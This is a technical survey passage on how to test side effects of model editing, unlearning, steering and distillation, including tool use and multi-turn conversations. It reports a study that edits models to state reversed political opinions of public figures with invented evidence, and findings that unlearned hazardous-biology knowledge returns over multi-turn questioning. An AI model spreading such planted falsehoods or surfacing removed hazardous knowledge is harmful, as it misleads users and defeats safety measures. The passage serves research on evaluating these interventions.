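Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, checks this reasoning along with the answer. In one test, a model is edited to identify a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. With teacher forcing, the edit scores almost 100%. When the model writes freely, it identifies the UNAM library in its reasoning, rejects the edit and gives the original answer.

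The study scores the two kinds of failure separately. *Grounded success* measures whether the edit worked. The answer must match the new fact, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, must confirm that the reasoning relies on it. The other two scores measure damage. *Format rate* is the share of outputs with a properly marked reasoning section and answer, and *edit independence* is the share of unrelated questions on which the edit affects neither the reasoning nor the answer. The table gives results for Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with grounded success measured on a new photograph of the edited subject.

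| Method | Grounded success, image fits the edit | Grounded success, image contradicts it | Format rate | Edit independence, text questions | Edit independence, image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 68.7% | 22.4% | 0% | 59.5% | 47.5% |
| WISE | 35.8% | 7.2% | 0% | 86.3% | 39.2% |
| GRACE | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| IKE | 57.2% | 10.8% | 85.5% | 55.2% | 51.5% |

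The format rates show severe damage that teacher forcing can't detect, because the model never writes its own reasoning in that test. With WISE, 68% of the outputs were repetitive or garbled. GRACE scores high on edit independence mostly because its edits rarely take effect, as in the sequential tests by Yang and colleagues.

Checking the reasoning can show that a model reached the new answer without using the new fact, or that an irrelevant edit entered its reasoning without changing the answer. A test of the final answer alone would miss both failures, but the study doesn't show how common either is. Its largest gap, 99 points for WISE, is between teacher forcing and grounded success, so it combines the effect of free generation with the effect of checking the reasoning. In the library example, the freely written answer was also wrong, so a test of the answer alone would have caught the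 failure. The judge's standard is also unclear, because the fine-tuned model scored 68.7% for grounded success without ever producing a valid reasoning section.

The reasoning can also show that an edit worked when the final answer suggests that it failed. Huang and colleagues' method, CRANE, looks up the relevant edit and gives it to a model trained to use such facts. On multi-step questions paired with a contradictory image, the model used the edited fact in its reasoning 97% of the time but answered correctly only 41% of the time. Most of those errors must have come from other steps.

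Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They edited Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, and asked it the same questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. The edits were realistic updates, such as a new head of a company. They scored the final answers separately for the edited facts and for neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

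| Method | Edited facts, no reasoning | Edited facts, with reasoning | Neighbouring facts, no reasoning | Neighbouring facts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 5.3% | 76.3% | 88.6% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 9.6% | 80.7% | 83.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 17.5% | 85.9% | 92.1% |

Reasoning made almost all the edits fail but improved the answers about neighbouring facts, on which the unedited model scored 97%. Reasoning probably brings back the model's old knowledge, which undoes both the edit and some of its damage. In one example from a model trained with Gao and colleagues' own method, the reasoning starts with the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then describes it as fictional and returns to the old one. A tester who measured only locality, with reasoning on, would think these edits much safer than they are with reasoning off.

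### Damage by position

In the VeriCache study, a compressed model went wrong only after 200 lines of code, which shows why the position of errors matters. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot factual errors by token position in edited, steered or reinforcement-trained models. It is less clear whether one exists for unlearned models.

The closest test is Vitenko's (2026) study of activation steering, in *VERS*. The steering adds a vector at each paragraph break, which makes a small Qwen3 model spend less time doubting and rechecking its solutions to mathematics problems. To check whether these additions build up over a long answer, Vitenko compared paragraphs at the same position in answers to 120 questions. Without steering, about 40% of paragraphs after the fifth started with a word of doubt such as "Wait". With steering, at most 0.5% did at any position up to the 50th. A random vector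 of the same length made little difference. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, and paragraphs stayed about as long as before.

This is evidence against a gradual breakdown, but the test didn't check whether the statements in each paragraph were true. It also counted only English words of doubt, so it couldn't detect a switch into another language. On hard competition problems, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

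Vitenko also ran 789 finished answers through the model with and without the steering vector. The probabilities of 99.1% of tokens outside the steered paragraph breaks stayed within about 20% of their unsteered values. But both runs used the same text, as in teacher forcing, so the comparison leaves out any harm caused by the model writing something different earlier in the answer.

Other studies plot how much a model has changed at each position. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, *Sparse but Critical* found that average divergence was largest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports a similar early peak in KL divergence after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. By contrast, *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found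 that a classifier could barely tell from the first tokens which of several steering vectors was active, but did much better on later tokens.

*AnyEdit* (2025) found that long target answers are harder to edit because changing a single token's internal state has less influence on them. If a plot counted every departure from the new fact as an error, this failure of the edit would be mistaken for damage. Divergence curves can also understate damage, because they can fall to zero after an error that the rest of the answer builds on, as in the earlier Champ de Mars example.

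## Testing conversations and tool use

In a conversation, a model's mistake stays in the prefix for all later turns, and the user responds to it. Tool results enter the prefix too. When a model requests a search or a booking, a program carries out the request and adds the result. A badly worded search can therefore add a page about the wrong subject, which the model then uses for its next request. A test that compares two models on isolated prompts can't show how such mistakes affect later turns.

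Tool use also depends heavily on a single token. Qwen models open a tool call with a special token, and Llama 3.1 opens one with the brace and quotation mark that begin a JSON object. If the model writes that token, the program treats what follows as a request to run, and otherwise it shows the user text. A change in one probability at one position can therefore determine whether a tool runs.

Tool errors come in several kinds, which need separate counts. The examples below assume that an edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

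| Error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Needless call | The user asks for another word for "tall", and the model searches the web | Include tasks that need no tool |
| Missed call | The model tells the user that it has booked a room, but never sent a request | Compare the answer with the log of calls |
| Wrong arguments | The user wants a hotel near the Champ de Mars, and the request names Rome | Compare every argument with the correct one |
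| Unused or misread result | The search result puts the hotel in Paris, and the model tells the user that it is in Rome | Compare the answer with what the tool returned |

A model that calls tools more often will usually miss fewer calls and make more needless ones, so overall accuracy can stay the same while both error rates change. Partial credit can hide wrong arguments, as it did in the VeriCache experiment. Scores on text are also a poor substitute for scores on actions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavior Beyond Text* that models often make unsafe tool calls for requests they refuse in chat.

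### Edited opinions under pressure

In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) reversed the recorded positions of American public figures in language models to find out whether an attacker could use editing for political manipulation. One edit, for example, was meant to make a model say that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. After ordinary edits, the models often stated the new opinion with no evidence, or with evidence against it. The researchers therefore asked the edited model to support its new claim, then edited again with the claim and the invented evidence together as the target.

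The test covered 200 of these edits in three-turn conversations. The user first asks for the person's position, then objects that the opposite is well known, then rephrases the objection. GPT-4.1 gave each answer 2 points if it stated the new opinion with consistent evidence, 1 if the evidence was missing, unsourced or contradictory, and 0 if the model gave up the new opinion. FT-M is a method that fine-tunes a single layer.

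| Model and editing method | First question | First objection | Second objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, ROME | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, FT-M | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, ROME | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, FT-M | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

These scores measure whether the edit lasts, not whether it damages anything else. They also don't show that edits are unusually fragile. Cao and colleagues note that language models tend to give in to insistent users, which may explain part of the fall. A useful control would put an unedited model under the same pressure to abandon a true statement.

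The effect of the conversation itself is less clear. In a separate test, the objection was the first message, before the model had given an answer. With ROME, the Llama model scored 1.21 in this test, compared with 0.65 when the objection followed its own answer. The Mistral model scored about the same in both (1.05 and 1.09). With FT-M, the Llama model again did worse in the conversation, but the Mistral model did better. The samples of edits were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single-turn challenge can't replace a test in conversation.

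The study measured side effects only in single turns, where they were large. On questions about the same person's other opinions, the unedited Llama model scored 1.73 out of 2 and the model edited with ROME scored 0.29. At that average, at least 71% of the answers must have scored zero, meaning they no longer gave the person's real position. Accuracy on three general reasoning benchmarks barely changed. Asking about those other opinions in the second and third turns would have shown whether the damage spreads or recedes as a conversation goes on.

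### Steered and unlearned models over several turns

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the most direct test of side effects over several turns. The researchers instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be dishonest or dismissive through its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. An unsteered copy of the model played the user. They ran 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion.

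One study compared three ways of steering. The simplest, uniform steering, adds the same vector at every token. The other two are selective, intervening only at tokens whose activations lie on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad behaviour. One moves the activation to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary. All three restored the wanted behaviour throughout the conversations. But in the ten-turn conversations, answers gradually became less coherent under uniform steering, while they stayed coherent under the two selective methods.

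The researchers had chosen each method's steering strength using single answers, which had to keep at least 90% of normal coherence. Uniform steering passed that check, so the single-turn test missed this side effect. It also didn't appear in the five-turn conversations, but those involved a different trait, so the study can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the trait.

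Uniform steering also caused the most repetition of whole sentences and of four-word sequences from earlier turns, while the reflecting method caused the least. Repetition rises in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to repeat, so the study plots unsteered conversations alongside the steered ones. Its coherence score covers only fluency, structure and grammar, so a steered model that made more factual errors in later turns could still have scored well.

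Evidence on unlearned models is more limited. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) turned 80 questions from the *TOFU* benchmark into dialogues that spread the sensitive details over several turns. The unlearned model forgot almost as reliably in dialogues (95%) as with single questions (96%). On the knowledge it was meant to retain, one score stayed at 0.92, but ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answers, fell from 0.92 to 0.82. That drop is a side effect of unlearning only if the original model's score falls less when the same questions are asked as dialogues.

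*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* tests whether forgotten knowledge returns when other questions and answers come before a question about hazardous biology. Many models that had unlearned by gradient ascent, which directly makes the forget answers less likely, or by the related method NPO, answered more accurately with this history than without it. Models that had unlearned with RMU, which disrupts the internal states connected with the topic, barely changed. In one model, earlier questions in the same format brought back some knowledge, and questions on the same topic brought back more. These results concern whether the unlearning succeeded, but they imply that a retain-set score from isolated questions may not hold in conversation either.

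### Unlearning in a complete agent

An agent is a model together with the program that gives it tools, and often a memory that lasts between conversations. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* introduces AUBench, which extends *TOFU* to agents. The tested models had unlearned 10 of the 200 invented authors. The test has 200 questions about those 10 authors and 3,800 about the others, used under four conditions: the model alone, with stored memories added to the prompt, with a search tool, and with both. The search tool covers 800 web pages stored on the test machine, so its results can't change between runs.

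The unlearning methods are gradient difference, the version with a KL penalty on retain examples, and NPO. Each cell in the table gives two F1 scores, in percent, for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The first score is for the forgotten authors and the second is for the retained ones.

| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
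| Llama 3.1, before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3, before unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
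| Qwen3, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Access to search lowered the scores for both forgotten and retained authors in all six unlearned models. On average, the score fell from 29.7% to 12.9% for forgotten authors and from 34.9% to 17.3% for retained authors. The models had become worse at answering questions in general, but a tester who looked only at the forgotten authors would conclude that search made the unlearning more thorough.

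The ranking of the methods also depends on the setting. On its own, the Qwen3 model with the KL penalty has the lowest score in both columns, so it seems to have forgotten the most and suffered the most damage. With memory and search, it has the highest score in both. A developer who chose a method by testing only the bare model would therefore have rejected the one that best preserved the finished agent's usefulness, although that agent also answered the most questions about the authors it was supposed to forget.

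The log of tool calls helps to explain some of these scores. These are the results for questions about retained authors:

| Model and method | Used search (search only) | Empty answers (search only) | Used search (with memory) | Empty answers (with memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gradient difference | 97.4% | 0.0% | 85.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, KL | 97.8% | 0.0% | 79.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, NPO | 48.5% | 0.0% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
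| Qwen3, gradient difference | 80.6% | 52.9% | 21.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3, KL | 57.8% | 23.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3, NPO | 76.4% | 25.2% | 11.7% | 5.9% |

Much of Qwen3's low score with search comes from empty answers. The Llama models always wrote something, so their errors came from what they searched for or how they used the results. In one example, Qwen3 after NPO was asked about the early life of Raven Marais, an invented author, and described the childhood of another, Simon Makoni. The scores alone can't show whether the search found the wrong page or the model misread the right one.

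AUBench did not run the original models with memory or tools, so the drop with search could have nothing to do with unlearning. The Qwen3 model with the KL penalty shows why a comparison with the original models matters. Adding the search tool to its memory setup raised its score on the retained questions from 48.8% to 63.0%, yet it used the tool on only 0.1% of them. The search results can't explain the gain, so something else about the setup, such as the wording of the prompt, must have changed the answers.

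There is still some evidence of a side effect despite this problem. The three Llama models started from the same original, and one used search on 48.5% of retained questions while another used it on 97.8%. Whatever the original model's rate was, at least one method must have shifted it by more than 24 percentage points. The forget scores are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the memory and the web pages include the forgotten authors.

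### When tools help

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, ran the comparison that AUBench lacks. They made models unlearn facts about real public figures, then tested the original and unlearned models as agents with web search and a database of famous people. They also ran the same agent program with all tools switched off, to separate the effect of the tools from that of the different prompt. The table shows how much of the reference answers about the forgotten people appeared in the responses of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

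| Model | Alone | Agent without tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7% | 62.2% | 74.6% |
| After NPO | 44.6% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| After NPO and training with tools | – | 45.1% | 47.5% |

Here tools raised the scores, including those for related people, which rose from 52.7% to 63.8% in the original model and from 52.6% to 60.6% after NPO. In AUBench, tools lowered the scores. One possible reason is that the AUBench models had trained on thousands of bare questions and answers before the unlearning, which may already have weakened their use of tools. The scoring also differs, because the F1 score in AUBench penalises extra words, so longer answers based on search results would lose points there but not here.

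The last row of the table shows the effect of Agentic Tool Unlearning, the method the paper proposes. After ordinary unlearning, the model is trained with reinforcement learning in simulated environments with tools. Another model reads the complete trajectory (all tool calls, results and answers). It gives low rewards for seeking or revealing the forgotten facts and high rewards for correct, helpful answers to other questions. This training risks teaching the model to avoid tools in general.

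Chen and colleagues checked for this with 40 tasks in four families of tools that the training had not included: airline booking, project management, spreadsheets and a simulated command line. The original model got 32 tasks right (80.0%), the model after NPO 37 (92.5%), and the model after the additional training 35 (87.5%). The result rules out a general collapse in tool use, but a loss of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a test this small.

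The scoring would also miss some damage, such as a second, unwanted booking, because it counted an answer as correct if it contained the right text. The training also sometimes affected related knowledge. When the researchers applied it after four different unlearning methods, scores on related people with tools available rose by about one point in two cases and fell by 4.8 and 6.1 points in the others.

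### A drift towards calling tools

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's next-token distributions. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student with two teachers, one specialised in tool calls and the other in direct answers, and assigned each training example to the appropriate teacher. The student wrote most of the training text itself, as in reinforcement learning.

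On 4,000 test decisions, half of which required a tool, the student made 91.5% of the necessary calls, compared with 68.5% for the base model. But it called a tool in 14.2% of the cases that needed none, up from 7.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 80.7% to 88.6%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed that unnecessary calls nearly doubled.

A small divergence budget might not have caught it either. By the two-outcome formula, for models that sample their answers at random, a rise from 7.2% to 14.2% requires an average whole-response divergence (base model first) of only about 0.024 nats, or 0.00024 nats per token over a 100-token answer.

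The cause was that each teacher returned probabilities for only its 32 most likely tokens, to save computation. When the right response was a direct answer, those tokens held 99.99% of the teacher's probability, but the token that opens a tool call was among them on only 0.4% of prompts. When it was missing, the loss did not directly correct a student that gave it too much probability. The teacher for tool calls always included the token, so training mostly pushed its probability up.

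Average divergence did not reveal this. The per-token divergence between student and teacher, measured with a symmetric variant of KL, was about the same on examples that called for a tool as on those that didn't (ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.73 to 1.43). These averages compare the student with its teachers, so they don't show how far the student had moved from the base model. They also cover only the teacher's top 32 tokens, which usually don't include the token that mattered.

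Shen and colleagues also measured how that token affects the rest of the response. On the same prompts, they forced the student to open with either a tool call or a direct answer, then let it continue freely. The average divergence per token was 27 times as high after the wrong opening as after the right one when the tool teacher scored the continuations, and 2.7 times as high with the other teacher. The two versions had the same distribution at the first token, so the difference came entirely from what followed that choice.

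The researchers then restored the missing probability during training, first only at the start of the answer and then at every position. The table shows where tool calls appeared in the answers.

| Training | No call needed: call at the start | No call needed: call later | Call needed: no call made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Corrected at the first token | 3.1% | 10.4% | 8.5% |
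| Corrected at every token | 3.1% | 0.7% | 20.9% |

Correcting only the first token mostly delayed the unnecessary tool calls, because the model wrote a few words and then made them. Someone testing only the first token would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The full correction removed most of the unnecessary calls, but it also removed many necessary ones.

The problem continued in longer interactions. In 800 tasks with several user turns, the student made three or more tool calls in a row in 15.1% of turns, compared with 5.1% for a model trained on fixed examples of both kinds. With the correction applied at every token, this rate fell to 6.8%, but the share of dialogues with no errors in the calls or their effects also fell, from 7.0% to 3.4%. A drop in consecutive calls alone is therefore not evidence of a better agent.

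The specific cause applies to the four interventions only if they use a similar shortcut, such as a KL penalty that covers just the most likely tokens. The measurement problem applies to all four, because an edit, an unlearning step or a steering vector can change the probability of starting a tool call without much changing an average over all tokens. A tester should look for calls anywhere in the answer and report needless and missed calls separately.

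### A minimal test

These studies suggest a fairly simple design for testing an agent:

1. Build a closed environment with a database, a few tools and a set of tasks. Some tasks should need a tool and others not, and some should involve facts close to the target of the intervention. Write down the correct final state of the database for each task in advance.
2. Before every run, restore the same starting state, including the files, the stored memories, the conversation so far and the simulated date.
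3. Give each task to both the base model and the modified model, with the same instructions, tools and sampling settings. Repeat each run several times, because even the same model can take a different path the second time.
4. Run both models in the same agent program with the tools switched off as well.
5. After each run, compare the whole database with the correct final state, so that unwanted extra changes also count as errors.
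6. Classify the first error in each failed run as a needless call, a missed call, wrong arguments or a misused result.
7. Count the tasks on which only the base model succeeded and those on which only the modified model did.

Pairing the runs by task removes the variation due to differences in task difficulty. The number of pairs needed for a test then depends mainly on how often the two models' outcomes differ.

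The state a model leaves behind after using its tools matters more than its closing message. In the hotel example, a judge who read only the replies would rate both models equally, but the database would show that one model booked a hotel in Paris and the other in Rome.

Once the two models have acted differently, they face different situations, and a later failure may only be a consequence of the first one. To find out, the tester can copy the base model's history up to a chosen turn, give it to both models and compare their next actions. Like teacher forcing, this doesn't test the changed model on histories it produced itself, so it can supplement the free runs but not replace them. The simulated user's messages can be fixed in advance or written by a model during the run. Fixed messages keep the runs comparable but may stop making sense after an unexpected answer, while a model can respond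 sensibly but adds variation of its own.

Some harmful actions also leave the database unchanged. For example, if a model puts a customer's medical details into a web search, every record may still be correct at the end, and the disclosure will appear only in the log of tool calls.

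## Looking for effects that nobody listed in advance

Claim lists, retain sets and tool tasks all depend on someone guessing where the damage might be. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect that few testers would have guessed. Many unlearning methods train directly on the answers the model should forget, usually to make them less likely. This also distorts the probabilities of the same words in unrelated contexts, where they may be correct. In multiple-choice questions, it can make the forgotten answer so much less likely than the other options that its low probability gives it away. The broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code was just as hard to foresee.

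Researchers have tried to find such effects by measuring many behaviours at once, training a program to search for failures, and predicting the damage before making the change.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Ong and colleagues used a fixed list of 67 behaviours, such as empathy, the use of analogies and strictness in refusing requests. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. They steered the model along each behaviour in turn and measured all the others, which gave them a *cross-effect matrix* with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured one. They found that steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average.

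Take the entry for the effect of steering empathy on the use of analogies. The model answers 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets that range from ambiguous requests and coding problems to borderline harmful questions. For each prompt, it writes four answers at each of five steering strengths. The strengths run in equal steps from steering away from empathy, through no steering, to steering towards it. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rates the use of analogies in every answer on a scale from 1 to 4. A straight line fitted to the ratings for prompt $p$ then has the slope

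$$\hat{\beta}_p = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s_p(\alpha)}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $\bar{\alpha}$ its average, $s_p(\alpha)$ the rating of an answer, and both sums run over the 20 answers to that prompt. The matrix entry is the average of the 96 slopes. To turn it into points on the rating scale, Ong and colleagues multiply it by the width of the range of strengths.

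Suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average rating rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4. The slope is 0.4/0.04 = 10, and the effect, measured between the two extremes, is 0.4 points. Going from no steering to full steering in either direction would change the rating by about 0.2 points. The researchers chose the range separately for each behaviour and stopped before the text became repetitive or much harder for the unsteered model to predict. The matrix therefore describes side effects in text that still reads normally.

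An effect counts as significant if its slope differs reliably from zero across the prompts, after correcting for the thousands of entries tested. The table gives the main results.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering could reliably change | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of steered–measured pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
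| Pairs of behaviours with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Rank correlation between two halves of the prompts | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Some effects were much larger than the median. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised the rating for initiative (offering unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied a lot. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

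When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Retesting both effects in each pair confirmed all 39 pairs in that model, 89 of the 90 that could be retested in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B. A tester therefore can't assume from A's effect on B that B affects A in the same way.

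Many of the effects share a cause. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions, or more terse, and this single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Differences in length alone explain at most 19%. A developer who steers almost any behaviour should therefore check whether the answers have become more or less elaborate. That check isn't enough, because in about half of the significant effects most of the change was unrelated to this pattern. In the two Gemma models, this was especially true of effects on safety.

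### How far to trust the matrix

When effects were averaged over all six sets of prompts, the two halves of the prompts gave similar matrices, and at least 99% of the 100 largest effects had the same direction in both. Differences between the sets were much less reproducible, with a correlation of 0.28 in Gemma-3-4B. A developer therefore can't reliably use the matrix to tell that a side effect occurs in coding help but not in emotional support.

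Steering in a random direction changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general. But the control covered only six entries of the matrix and used one random seed.

A second judge from another developer, Qwen-3.6-27B, rated some of the same answers, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. The first judge agreed less closely with a person. Without seeing its scores, one of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours. The correlation between the corrected ratings and the judge's reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and using analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30. Two language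 models can agree because they share a misunderstanding, so for the other 11 behaviours, a change in the rating may not be a change that a person would notice.

The straight-line fit can also miss a side effect completely. If steering towards empathy and steering away from it both make a model less careful, the ratings form an arch and the fitted slope may be zero. Ong and colleagues looked for curves and found mostly slight ones, but they checked only entries with a significant slope, which excludes this case.

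The full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, each rated on all 67 behaviours, for a total of about 8.6 million ratings. Based on the researchers' running times, this takes 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model. Adding a behaviour to the list takes comparatively little compute because the judge can rate the existing answers again, but adding a new kind of prompt means generating new answers for every steered behaviour.

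### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can often change a model's behavior with a prompt, so the side effects of steering matter most in comparison with those of prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, a benchmark that makes this comparison for 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Two of the methods are prompting, two are fine-tuning and 19 are activation steering. Each is meant to make the model bring one of 500 concepts into its answers.

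SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures whether the concept appears, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

- whether the answer is relevant to the request, and whether it is fluent;
- language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and the following of precise instructions;
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias;
- how often the model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones.

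The last three cover how well the steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

For each side-effect metric, the researchers subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and divide by the range of the scale. They reverse the sign where a lower score is better. The average of the eleven results is the *composite side effect*. A value of 0.12 means the scores got worse by an average of 12% of their range.

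Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting method also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, a steering method that learns how strongly to steer at each token, expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did. In the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12. A developer who needs the concept expressed that strongly may accept this side effect. For most methods with an adjustable strength, stronger steering produced larger side effects.

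The result could depend on giving all eleven metrics equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both the concept and the side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage should therefore look at those scores directly.

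It also helps to look at the separate scores because the composite counts improvements as negative damage, so a gain in one area can cancel a loss in another. Weak steering towards some concepts did raise the smaller model's score on the general knowledge test, and the gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the steering direction.

Part of the measured damage, including some loss of relevance, is also intended. The steering methods were trained on examples from a model instructed to include the concept even if the result was not fully coherent. The prompts similarly included instructions to mention the concept even where it seems out of place. This complicates the absolute figures more than the comparison between methods, because all the methods had similar instructions and prompting still did less damage.

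### Steering in unfamiliar languages

The researchers trained the steering methods on English text, then tested them on the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows four of the methods on the smaller model. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model in the same language, on a scale from 0 to 2. HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, and DiffMean uses the usual difference between average activations.

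| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

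With HyperSteer and DiffMean, the concept came through just as strongly in the other languages, but the loss of relevance and fluency at least doubled. Checking only whether the steering still worked would have missed this. Thirteen methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as well as steering, had a large enough effect to compare. Relevance fell further in the other languages for 11 of them, and fluency for 9, though some of these differences are tiny, such as the fluency difference for prompting.

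Both batteries score single responses. SteerScope cuts off the answers it rates for relevance and fluency at 128 tokens, and for four of the question sets it only checks which answer option has the highest probability. The mathematics and instruction-following tests allow up to 1,024 tokens. Ong and colleagues allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens but gave each answer one rating per behaviour, which doesn't show where in the text a change occurs. The steered Llama model that became less coherent over ten turns would probably have passed tests like these. SteerScope's scores for relevance and fluency also wouldn't reflect a factual error, such as placing the Champ de Mars in Rome.

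### Training a program to find lost knowledge

A fixed battery uses the same questions for every model, even though two unlearning methods may damage different things. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead use the unlearned model's answers to guide the search for damage. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from information in the forget set.

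Their search works as follows:

1. Take keywords from the forget set and have a language model write harmless questions about them. If the forget set explains how to mix chemicals for a bomb, one question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The paper calls this *adjacent knowledge*.
2. Write similar questions from the retain set, and use both groups as starting points for a question generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.
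3. Train the generator with reinforcement learning. It writes a question, the unlearned model answers, and a judge gives a reward from 0 to 10. Invalid questions earn 0, valid questions with gibberish answers earn 10, and other valid questions earn more the worse the answer is. The generator also gets a bonus for questions that differ from its earlier ones.
4. Keep every question that earned a 10 at any time during training. The paper calls these questions *latent knowledge*.
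5. Use GPT-4o mini to remove invalid questions from both groups, as well as those that overlap with the forget set, then thin out near-duplicates among the latent questions.

Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. They used LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD to remove 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. LLMU and GAKL both use gradient ascent, while NPOGD combines NPO with training on retain examples. The table shows the share of answers that got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, after unlearning. Before unlearning, this share was zero for adjacent questions and at most 1% for latent ones.

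| Method | Lowest score, adjacent questions | Lowest score, latent questions | MT-Bench, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
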